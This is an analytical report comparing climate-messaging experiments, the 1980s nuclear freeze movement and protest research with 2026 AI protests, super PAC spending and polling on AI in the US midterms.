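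Facts can also change a belief without changing what people plan to do. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults. Some participants learned how much various actions reduce emissions, or how to shrink their own carbon footprint. They came to think these actions were more effective, but did not intend to do more of them. Others imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This raised intentions more than any other exercise, although it didn't change how effective people thought the actions were.

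Intentions are weak evidence of behaviour, but researchers rely on them heavily. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a review of messages that link the environment to health, counted 24 studies of behaviour, only ten of which recorded what people actually did.

Accuracy still matters. Hornsey and colleagues found that public acts and support for carbon taxes were more closely linked to believing that humans cause climate change than to believing that it is happening. This makes sense, because someone who thinks climate change is natural has little reason to want a carbon tax. The equivalent for AI might be knowing which companies build the most capable models and which governments could restrain them.

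### Eleven messages in 63 countries

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues report the largest experiment on climate messages. They asked other researchers to propose messages, chose eleven, and tested them on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant was randomly given either one of the messages or, for comparison, an unrelated passage from a novel. Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and support for nine policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media.

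Finally, participants could do some tedious work to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 two-digit numbers, and participants had to click on those with an even first digit and an odd second one (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*). The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight pages.

| Outcome | Most effective message | Effect, against the comparison group |
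|---|---|---|
| Belief, from 0 to 100 | Making climate change feel closer to one's own life | 2.3 points higher |
| Support for policies, from 0 to 100 | Writing a letter for a child to read in the future | 2.6 points higher |
| Willingness to share a fact online | A gloomy account of the consequences | 12.1% more sharing |
| Pages of work for trees, from 0 to 8 | None | No increase; several messages reduced it |

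The message that worked best for one outcome could worsen another. Of the eleven messages, the gloomy account produced the most sharing, but people who read it planted fewer trees, and it reduced support for policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

The tree-planting results may understate the messages' effect. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants may have been tired or short of time. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for this, five other messages increased tree planting. Also, 53% of the comparison group completed all eight pages, the maximum, and a message could not increase tree planting among people who would have done that anyway.

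More importantly, the messages hardly changed belief. The average rating was already about 86 out of 100, and the best message raised it by 2.3 points. *Machine learning identifies key individual and nation-level factors predicting climate-relevant beliefs* (Todorova, Steyrl and colleagues, 2025) reports how widely belief and tree planting varied among 4,635 participants in the same project. Hornsey and colleagues put the correlation between belief and private behaviour at 0.17. Given that variation, if the correlation were entirely causal and applied to this task, 2.3 points of extra belief would produce about one more tree for every eighteen people, which the trial could easily have missed. On the same assumptions, a sceptic whose belief rose by 50 points would plant about one more tree.

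So the trial is good evidence that a few minutes of persuasion won't make people who are already convinced work harder, but it can't show what would happen if a doubtful public became convinced. Todorova and colleagues give a reason to expect behaviour to change less than opinion. They predicted each outcome from 19 facts about people and their countries, such as age, politics, trust in climate science and national development. These facts explained 57% of the variation in belief and 46% in support for policies, but only 10% in tree planting. People who thought scientists agreed about climate change believed in it more, but did not plant significantly more trees.

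### Private acts and public acts

The tree task resembles private acts such as recycling or saving energy at home. Public acts, such as signing a petition or giving money to a campaign, are meant to change what governments, companies or other people do. Hornsey and colleagues found that belief predicted both kinds weakly, with correlations of 0.17 for private behaviour and 0.19 for public behaviour. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that belief and behaviour have in common, about 3 to 4%.

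Belief predicted political opinions better. It had a correlation of 0.38 with putting the environment before the economy, 0.32 with support for particular climate policies, and 0.21 with support for a price on carbon. The correlations were weaker when the question was more specific and the cost to the respondent was more obvious. Hornsey and colleagues didn't test whether the differences between these correlations could be due to chance, and many of the studies can't show whether belief caused the behaviour.

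Intentions were a better guide to behaviour for public acts than for private ones. The correlation with belief fell from 0.32 for private intentions to 0.17 for private behaviour, but only from 0.25 to 0.19 for public acts. One likely reason is that private acts often depend on circumstances, such as whether a commuter has a bus to take, while almost anyone can do something public like signing a petition.

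Hornsey and colleagues give no separate figure for whether belief in climate change affects how people vote. Belief and party have a correlation of 0.30, but many voters may have adopted their party's view of the climate instead of choosing a party because of it.

Even people who are very worried about climate change often take no public action. *Role model narratives are underutilized in Instagram and TikTok climate action posts* cites American research on the roughly one in four people who see climate change as an urgent threat and strongly support action. Only 34% of them take part in climate activism, while 46% say they would be willing to.

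Some messages may narrow this gap. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 messages on 31,324 Americans, this time measuring mostly public acts. The most consistently effective message described campaigns that had succeeded, told people that taking part could make them happier, and asked them to write about such experiences. It raised a combined score for joining, sharing, talking and marching by 10 percentage points, and a second score, for petitions, letters and support for climate-friendly politicians, by 6. For people who already accept a risk, evidence that acting works may matter more than further evidence of the risk.

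However, these scores combine actions people reported taking with actions they only committed to taking. In the comparison group, only 22% reported signing up for a climate organisation's newsletter, but 65% committed to attending events such as climate marches, far more than the share of Americans who actually attend them.

The letters are better evidence, because Goldwert and colleagues delivered them to participants' representatives. In the comparison group, 41% wrote one. A message that presented protecting the environment as patriotic raised the odds of writing by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%. As with the British petition on AI, the rate would probably be lower outside a study, especially since these participants didn't have to find an address or send anything. Only a quarter of participants replied to a follow-up two weeks later, too few to show whether the effects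 lasted.

*Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* covers a longer period. People who received moral arguments for climate action had a 34% higher rate of civic and political acts than the comparison group. They recorded at least one such act on about 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 for that group. But these acts included looking up information and talking to friends, so it is unclear how much extra pressure politicians received.

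### Misjudging what other people would do

People may also hold back because they think few others would join them. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Global Climate Change Survey asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes, but on average people guessed that only 43% of others in their country would. The average guess was too low in every country. Psychologists call such a shared mistake about what others think pluralistic ignorance.

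Underestimating others' willingness to pay matters because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute to a common good if they expect others to. In the survey, each extra percentage point in someone's guess about others went with a rise of almost half a point in their own chance of saying yes. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise the share of the world's people willing to pay by about 12 percentage points. But the cause could run the other way, since generous people may assume that others are like them.

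So far, experiments have not produced anything like that gain. One of the eleven messages in the 63-country trial gave the share of people in each participant's country or region who considered climate change a global emergency. It had no effect on belief, support for policies or sharing. Geiger and colleagues told people in eleven countries how many of their compatriots believed in human-caused climate change, which most had underestimated. This made them very slightly more willing to voice their opinion, but no more willing to change their lifestyle or to make climate change a government priority. In a small follow-up in Brazil, the message raised people's estimates of how many others believed by about 11 points, so the weak results probably weren't due to people ignoring it.

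Both experiments corrected people's estimates of what others believe, but not of what others would pay. Someone could learn that nearly all her neighbours believe in climate change and still expect none of them to contribute any money. A message about how much others are willing to pay might work better.

The 69% may be too high, because saying yes to an interviewer doesn't commit anyone to paying. If many of these people would not actually pay, the pessimistic guess of 43% could be closer to the truth about behaviour. The researchers checked their survey question in the United States, where people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said no. That shows the answer is related to what people do, but not that 69% would pay every month. In an interview republished in Eco-Business' *Why the global backing for climate action is ‘underestimated’*, the researchers also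 warned against treating support in their survey as support for any specific policy.

Goldwert and colleagues cite research showing that policymakers also underestimate how many of their constituents support clean energy, partly because they hear more often from conservatives and interest groups. Letters from constituents could correct this even if they contain nothing new about the climate. But some politicians may know what voters think and disagree with them. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* reports a wider split between left and right among politicians than among citizens across the eight democracies it covers.

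### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

AI and climate change pose the same collective action problem, and in both cases many more people are concerned than act. If two-thirds of Americans already see at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, the climate evidence suggests that campaigners would gain more by giving them something useful to do, and showing that it works, than by raising that share to three-quarters.

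But nothing a person can do about AI is equivalent to cutting her own emissions. Giving up a yearly flight lowers her emissions even if nobody else changes, while giving up a chatbot on her own has no comparable effect on AI risk. The results on policy support and public acts are therefore the most relevant to AI, and those on recycling, flying and tree planting have little bearing on it.

Some climate researchers fear that attention to personal carbon footprints distracts people from policy, and Sinclair and colleagues note that the oil company BP developed the footprint approach. People worried about AI are less likely to be distracted this way, but they also have no easy first step they can take alone.

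Frontier AI also has far fewer decision-makers. Billions of households and businesses burn fossil fuels, so cutting emissions means changing how most people live, and they see a carbon tax in their bills. A rule about testing or training frontier models would bind a few companies and place little noticeable burden on most voters. Since belief in climate change better predicts support for policies that burden the respondent less, belief in AI risk might lead to support for such rules more readily than climate belief does for carbon taxes. That could change if the rules made popular products worse or more expensive.

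Another difference is that scientists agree about the cause of climate change, but experts don't agree about the risk of extinction from AI. The belief that scientists agree had a correlation of 0.35 with belief in climate change, one of the strongest that Hornsey and colleagues found. Campaigners who describe AI risk accurately therefore can't appeal to expert agreement, which is one of the most persuasive facts about climate change.

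AI risk may also develop much faster than climate change. The public has had decades to hear about climate change, and governments have had time to adopt policies, drop them and try again. If AI becomes dangerous within a few years, habits and social norms may not have time to change gradually. But fast progress could make people act sooner, because they would see AI change their own work and their children's lives within a single term of office.

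## Mass protest: the nuclear freeze campaign and protests against AI companies

Nuclear war resembles the worst AI risks more closely than climate change does, because it could kill a large part of humanity very quickly and a few governments control the weapons. In the early 1980s, millions of Americans with no expertise in nuclear weapons became worried enough to vote, sign petitions and march for a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop adding to their arsenals. Some AI protesters now openly copy this campaign, which won enormous support. But the two governments never negotiated a freeze, and writers still disagree about how much the campaign achieved.

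### A demand that needed no expertise

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, spoke to a coalition of peace groups that wanted the United States to stop producing nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. According to the historian Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. In April 1980 she and three peace groups published a four-page proposal for a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

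President Lyndon Johnson had already suggested a freeze in the 1960s, but the Soviet government had fewer weapons then and feared that a freeze would keep it permanently behind. By 1980 the two arsenals were roughly equal, so a freeze would not give either country a lasting lead.

*Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026), an article urging AI campaigners to copy the nuclear freeze, quotes Forsberg's view that most people avoid campaigns against single weapons, which involve technical arguments. To support a freeze, people had to know roughly that each country could already destroy the other and that both were still building weapons, but not how a missile finds its target. An accurate high-level understanding of AI risk would involve a similar level of detail.

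Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large organisations and the wider public, and only then enter electoral politics. Activists in western Massachusetts didn't wait, and collected 12,000 signatures to put a freeze on the ballot in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, a long-standing critic of arms control, won the presidency the same day. The historian Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried.

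The campaign then grew very fast. It put its headquarters in St. Louis, in the middle of the country, to avoid looking like a project of East Coast radicals. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. A month later, a former White House nuclear specialist organised talks, films and vigils about the effects of nuclear war, attended by people in 650 communities. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million American signatures to the US and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

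That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, which together held about a third of the American electorate. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the other places. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it. The House passed a freeze resolution that spring, but the Senate, where Reagan's Republicans had a majority, rejected a similar one.

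The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan beat them with about 59% of the vote. If voters still held the opinions that pollsters had found the year before, more than half of Reagan's voters supported the freeze he opposed. The issue had low salience. Many Americans had marched for a freeze, or voted for one when it was the only question, but it didn't decide the presidential election.

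Maar gives two other reasons why the issue faded. Politicians had used the freeze's popularity to get elected and then compromised on the resolution in Congress. And in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which offered frightened voters an alternative to the freeze.

### Whether the movement changed arms control

The Reagan administration took the campaign seriously. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many colleagues saw it as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later the national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who travelled the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan said foreign agents had helped to start the campaign, although the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it. His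 staff were more respectful in private. In an April 1982 memo, they warned that the freeze could crowd out every public issue except jobs, and an aide advised adopting the campaign's language to win over some of its supporters.

Wittner argues that this pressure changed policy as well as language. In April 1982, soon after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained a hot issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that protest pushed American governments towards arms control.

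European protesters may have had an even more direct effect. Huge crowds opposed a US plan to station new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the zero option, an offer to cancel the missiles if the Soviets scrapped their own. According to an account on History News Network, a State Department official told a British activist, with a chuckle, that the government had got the idea from the protesters' banners. Most observers thought Reagan expected the Soviets to refuse, and for years they did. But in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished these missiles on both sides. Even an insincere concession can matter if it commits a government to terms that the other side may one day accept.

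Other writers credit Reagan, Gorbachev or the arms build-up. The historian Paul Lettow, and Martin and Annelise Anderson, who had access to Reagan's circle and papers, portray Reagan as having long wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. According to an essay on ZNetwork, George Bush said in a speech that Reagan's military spending had ruined the Soviets, and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. Gorbachev took office in March 1985, when the American campaign was already losing momentum, and no treaty was likely without him. Wittner replies that the Western peace movement had converted Gorbachev himself. Gorbachev did say that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, but he wanted good relations with the Western public, which gave him a reason to say so.

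Reagan's remark to his secretary of state fits both accounts. He would hardly have thought of abolishing nuclear weapons if he didn't want to, but he raised the idea as something to do if the political pressure got worse. The movement probably changed what Reagan said and made arms talks more attractive to him before a willing partner appeared. It is much harder to show that the 1987 treaty would have failed without the movement.

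Wittner counts the campaign's demand for a freeze as a success because both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by the early 1990s. But by then the Soviet Union was collapsing, which would have slowed its weapons programme in any case. An essay from the Foreign Policy Association instead argues that Reagan weakened the movement by adopting the cause of disarmament, and that people then lost sight of the original goal, a halt to production.

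### A film that reached 100 million people

On 20 November 1983 nearly 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on Lawrence, Kansas. Few other warnings about a catastrophic risk have reached so many people at once. Supporters of Reagan's policies feared the film would turn the country against them, and some demonstrated outside television stations. ABC, which broadcast the film, cut a scene in which an American missile heading for Europe sets off the war. White House staff listed 26 ways to respond to the film.

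The film seems to have changed few Americans' opinions, judging by surveys taken before and after the broadcast (Adams et al., *Before and After The Day After*, 1986). One likely reason is that viewers already knew nuclear war would be terrible, and most already supported a freeze.

The film also proposed no remedy for the disaster it showed, so a badly shaken viewer could support either the freeze or the build-up. Gergen advised Reagan to ask the public how to prevent a nuclear holocaust, and to give his own policies of deterrence and arms reduction as the answer.

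Reagan saw the film before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He had already been saying since April 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the film didn't give him that view.

### What rain can show about protests

Arguments about the freeze campaign's effect are hard to settle because we can't observe what would have happened without it. A University of Notre Dame article (2025) claims that progress on limiting nuclear weapons has usually come from protest and organised advocacy. Its examples are all successes, so they can't show how often protest fails. A correspondent points out in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017) that clear cases of protest changing policy are harder to find in democracies than in dictatorships.

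Comparing places with large and small protests isn't enough to show whether protests change votes. Large crowds gather where many people already agree with the protesters, and those places might have voted the same way without any protest. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used the weather to get around this problem.

On 15 April 2009, the deadline for American tax returns, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held more than 500 rallies across the United States. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part. The date was fixed in advance, and rain kept some people at home. Rainier places may also differ politically, so Madestam and colleagues compared places with a similar chance of rain on an April day. Which of these places stayed dry was a matter of luck, so some had larger rallies than others for reasons unrelated to politics, roughly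 as if a researcher had assigned them at random.

Economists call this the instrumental variables method. In its simplest form it divides one difference by another:

effect of protest = difference in later votes between dry and rainy places ÷ difference in rally attendance between them

Madestam and colleagues estimated that each additional 0.1% of the population at a rally added 1.9 percentage points to the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections. With invented attendance figures, for example, the estimate would follow if rallies drew 0.2% of the population in dry places and 0.1% in rainy ones, and the Republican share was 1.9 points higher in the dry places. At that rate, 700 additional protesters in a district with 700,000 inhabitants and 200,000 voters would produce about 3,800 additional Republican votes, or more than five each.

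Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts, and Democrats were more likely to retire if it had not rained on the local rally.

The calculation assumes that rain affected votes only by reducing the number of protesters. Rain might also have spoiled the mood or kept television cameras away, in which case the result would still show that a successful rally matters, but the figure per protester would be wrong. To check whether chance could explain their findings, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall from other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. None of these dates gave an effect as large.

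One afternoon of rallies affected an election a year and a half later. Madestam and colleagues think this is because people met at the rallies, formed local groups and went on to persuade their neighbours. Places with dry weather that day later had more active groups and gave more money to the movement. The effect also lasted. It should have faded if politicians had merely treated the crowds as a sign of what voters wanted, since they would have got better information from other sources over time.

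This is strong evidence that protest can cause political change, but the Tea Party had advantages that many movements lack. It mostly supported one of the two main parties, and congressional elections were due the following year. Its rallies were spread over hundreds of counties, so many members of Congress had one in their district, and a single march in a capital city may work differently.

### Protests against AI companies

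PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants to halt the development of more advanced AI until there are reliable safety measures and democratic controls. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that the group's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, had two participants. In February 2026, hundreds of people protested in the part of London where OpenAI, Google and Meta have offices. *Monthly contestation updates* (Contentious Politics of AI Network, 2026) called a London protest from around that time the biggest ever against AI.

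Membership jumped in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and Evan Hubinger's warning that AI could kill everyone. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) described campaigners taking the warning to Downing Street. On 21 November PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far. Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) put the turnout at about 1,000, while Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) put it in the hundreds.

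Even if the higher figure is right and all the marchers were September recruits, at most about one recruit in twenty marched. Some of the others probably lived too far from London, but the low turnout still looks like the gap between signing and acting that researchers have found on climate change.

American protests have been smaller. In March 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race protested in San Francisco and asked company heads whether they would pause if every other major AI company did the same. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported that about two dozen people attended a rally outside a technology conference in the city in September. On 20 October a new organisation, Irreplaceable, held a national walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses. According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), about two dozen protesters came to OpenAI's office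 in San Francisco. If every city had drawn a crowd of that size, the walkout would have involved about 1,200 people.

The groups have different goals. Stop AI wants to end the AI industry. It began when two members of PauseAI wanted to use civil resistance, which PauseAI does not allow (UnHerd, *Inside the AI resistance*, 2026). PauseAI campaigns for safety and regulation, and it objected to being labelled anti-AI when Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* appeared. The climate group Extinction Rebellion and a British group called Pull The Plug led hundreds of people to Downing Street on 5 December. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* mentions surveillance, misinformation, copyright and environmental damage, but not extinction.

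It is hard to name a decision that any of these protests changed. On the day of PauseAI's September protest, Louise Haigh, the deputy to Britain's prime minister, told a trade union congress that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI, by which she meant its developers rather than the protesters at the gates of Downing Street. A committee of the British parliament has called for an AI law and an independent regulator, but its stated concern was human rights. The insiders' warnings alarmed ministers and protesters at the same time, so a government response that followed a protest may have had the same cause as the protest. Nobody has yet found a factor like rain, which affects turnout but not the warnings, to separate the protests' effect from that of the warnings.

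### How far AI protests resemble the freeze

Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* tells supporters that a million people filled Central Park in 1982 and that Washington and Moscow then backed away from nuclear war. This leaves out the five years that passed before the treaty, the change of Soviet leader and the freeze's defeat in the Senate. Critics dispute that the freeze is worth copying at all. In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the conservative commentator Rothman (2026) recalls that the columnist Charles Krauthammer called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

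"Freeze AI Now" is as simple as the demand of the 1980s but less exact. Forsberg named three activities that the two governments would have to stop. An AI freeze could apply to training larger models, releasing them, building data centres or using AI at all. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI's British branch, makes a clearer demand, asking companies only not to develop the next generation of AI. A vague slogan can bring together people who fear for their jobs, their water supply and their lives, which may be why Irreplaceable chose it. But it also makes it easier to present a token measure as meeting the demand. Congress diluted even the nuclear freeze, which was much more specific.

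AI campaigners also have some of the local organisation that the freeze had. PauseAI's *Get Involved* page offers tasks for people with five minutes, a few hours or several days to spare, and helps them set up local chapters. Irreplaceable lists 18 partner organisations, including a nurses' union and the Women's March. But the freeze could draw on churches, where people of different political views already met every week. All the major American religious bodies except the fundamentalist ones and 25 national trade unions supported it. Irreplaceable's partners are mostly progressive groups, which may make it harder to reach conservatives who share the same fears.

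The greatest difference between the two movements is size. The freeze campaign's New York rally was about a thousand times larger than PauseAI's largest protest. It took place just over two years after Forsberg published her proposal, whereas PauseAI's British branch has been protesting for three years. Yet a crowd of a thousand is not hopelessly small, since the average attendance in counties with a Tea Party rally was only 815. But AI protesters have not gathered crowds of that size in the districts of several hundred legislators.

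The protesters against AI companies have a few allies in office. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and Senator Chris Murphy has endorsed warnings about the race between companies. A leading senator from each party, Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, backed the nuclear freeze, and eventually so did a majority of the House.

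A freeze also needs a rival willing to accept it. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) notes that the Soviet leadership eventually embraced the nuclear freeze. That freeze was between equals, so it gave neither side an advantage. An AI freeze would preserve the lead of whichever country was ahead, much as Johnson's proposal would have done in the 1960s. SFist (2026) wrote that it seemed impossible to get all Chinese companies to agree to the San Francisco protesters' proposed pause. PauseAI's answer is an international treaty, but the treaty would have to offer something in return to the country that is behind.

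In another respect, AI protesters are better placed than Forsberg was. Reagan's officials toured the country in 1982 to argue against a freeze, whereas Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. Protesters can ask governments to make him and his competitors do so. But he has not endorsed the freeze they are marching for, and slower development could still produce the systems they fear.

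## Voting for candidates: the US midterm elections of 2026

The nuclear freeze was popular in the early 1980s, but it didn't decide who became president in 1984. The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were a similar test for AI. Halfway through Donald Trump's presidential term, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many state governors. AI companies, their investors and their critics spent tens of millions of dollars on the elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and dozens of towns voted the same day to restrict data centres. Commentators still disagree about how much AI had to do with the Democrats' victory.

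### Who spent money, and what they wanted

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Its main donors were the technology investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network wants light regulation and federal preemption, meaning a national law that stops states from making their own rules on AI.

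Public First, a rival network, wants binding safety rules for frontier AI and opposes preemption unless the federal rules are adequate. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide to groups that try to influence AI policy, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in this network. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, adds that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, although Dario Amodei, the company's head, gave $1 million himself. Each network runs one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

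Two smaller groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, mostly attacked candidates they considered close to the AI industry. Former Democratic campaign staffers run Tomorrow Together, and the donors to Guardrails Alliance include teachers' unions and people who work in AI. Both groups want politicians to see the industry's money as a liability.

The most expensive fight took place in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. (In a primary, voters choose a party's candidate for the main election.) Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of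 the vote.

The result looks like only a partial victory for the industry, because Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Encode AI, a campaign group, quotes Ball, a commentator friendly to the industry, who thought Leading the Future could reasonably have backed Bores. A lawyer for the group told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had polled in single digits before the attacks began, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may have helped him, but his supporters also outspent his opponents by almost two to one, and $15 million of advertising would probably have helped him even without a backlash.

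The results in November followed party lines.

| Group | Aim | Results in November, as Gage counts them |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation under one federal law | Lost three competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for frontier AI | Its Democrats won; four of the five Republicans listed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Defeat candidates close to the industry | All six targets lost |
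| Guardrails Alliance | Defeat candidates close to the industry | All five targets lost |

Public First's record suggests that its money affected these races less than the swing to the Democrats did. The network backed candidates of both parties for similar reasons, so if its support had decided the races, the Republicans it backed should have done better than they did. They may have run in races that were harder to win, but those races were harder partly because it was a bad year for Republicans.

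Every candidate the groups attacked lost, but that record is also less impressive than it looks. The groups had ten targets between them, counting Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio who was on both lists, only once. Nine of the ten were Republicans. If each of the nine had an 80% chance of losing without any attacks, and the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time. The true chance would be higher, because a national swing hurts all of a party's candidates at once. The Democratic wave can't easily explain the defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, because he was a Democrat, but one race is weak evidence.

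A network can also raise its success rate by supporting people who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An article republished by Rep. Lieu's office reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by July had won their primaries. Sledge found that by late October the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. Spending in a safe seat can still earn the goodwill of someone who will soon vote on AI laws, even if it doesn't change who wins.

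### Why the spending totals differ

Published totals for the election range from about $50 million to $250 million, mainly because they cover different groups and periods. Sledge's $50.7 million covers spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries. Gage's $72.3 million covers all super PACs focused on AI, and includes general election spending reported by 6 November. The industry side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted safety rules or attacked the industry's allies spent $44.4 million. White counted $79 million in AI spending across 68 seats in her tracker, and the $250 million in her article includes about $170 million from the cryptocurrency industry.

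Spending figures vary even for single races. Sledge counted $21.3 million spent on Bores by the two large networks, while Fortune (2026) reported $27 million, which included spending by other groups that supported him. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $3.2 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham according to official records, and $4.8 million according to press reports.

These figures also leave out much of the political spending on AI. Super PACs must report what they spend for or against named candidates, but Leading the Future raised over $100 million and had just over $20 million left, so it probably spent much of its money on other things, such as staff and policy advertising. The totals also exclude spending by ordinary campaigns. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent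 $140 million on advertising against data centres, more than all the AI super PACs spent on candidates.

### Why the polls seem to disagree

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. A week later, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, of the firm Cygnal, said that AI was the lowest-ranked option in his own survey, at 1% (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both figures can be right, because the pollsters asked different kinds of questions.

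*Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects several polls on the subject, and Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) adds one from before the campaign's final months.

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC exit poll | How much AI and data centres mattered to one's vote | 56% crucial or major (23% crucial) |
| AP Voter Poll | How much AI data centres mattered to one's vote | About 25% crucial |
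| TrueDot, October | The most important issue in one's vote | 3% data centres, 14th of 15 |
| Echelon Insights, June | The top issue, from a list of 16 | 1% AI |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove one's vote | 1% AI |

When people rate issues one at a time, they can call all of them important. In the NBC poll, 90% of voters called government corruption crucial or major, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war with Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI and data centres, these shares add up to 382%, so the average voter gave nearly four of the five issues one of those two ratings.

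When a poll lets people pick only one issue, the result leaves out everything else they care about. If 100 voters all worried most about prices and 56 of them also worried a good deal about AI, AI would get 56% on a question that asked them to rate each issue and zero on one that asked them to pick a single issue. In the Echelon poll, AI's share rose from 1% to 4% when the pollsters also counted second choices, but the cost of living rose from 29% to 46%, so AI was still far behind.

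The wording of a rating question matters too, because people often say an issue had some influence when they are asked only how much it mattered. TrueDot, in a poll that OpenAI paid for, randomly split its 1,952 respondents in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether these positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Only 33% of that half reported any influence.

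NBC also combined AI with data centres, so a voter angry about her electricity bill could count towards the 56% without ever having thought about loss of control or biological weapons. When TrueDot asked what worried people most about data centres, 23% chose higher bills and 15% chose harm from AI. The exit poll is therefore poor evidence of how many voters had AI risk in mind.

An issue's salience, measured in votes, is the share of people who would have chosen a different candidate or stayed at home if the issue had not existed. Polls that ask people to rate an issue's importance probably overstate this share. Polls that ask people to pick the most important issue can understate it, because a voter who picks prices may see two candidates as equally good on prices and choose between them on a second or third concern.

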